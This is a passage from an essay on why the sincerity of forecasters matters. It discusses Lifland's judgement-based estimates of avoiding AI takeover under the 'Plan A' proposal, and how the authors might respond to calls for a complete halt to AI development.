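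Sincerity also matters for numbers that rest mostly on judgement. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under *Plan A* and 25% if companies race at nearly full speed. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he is confident that *Plan A* is substantially better. Readers can examine his reasons but can't derive 72% from them, so the number is useful only if it is his honest estimate and his judgement is good.

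Beliefs also matter when someone has to predict what an author will do. Some of *Plan A*'s authors would probably support a campaigner for a complete halt if governments became willing to halt AI development and seemed likely to keep their word. One author told a critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". The campaigner might still see them as opponents, because they recommend building more capable AI.
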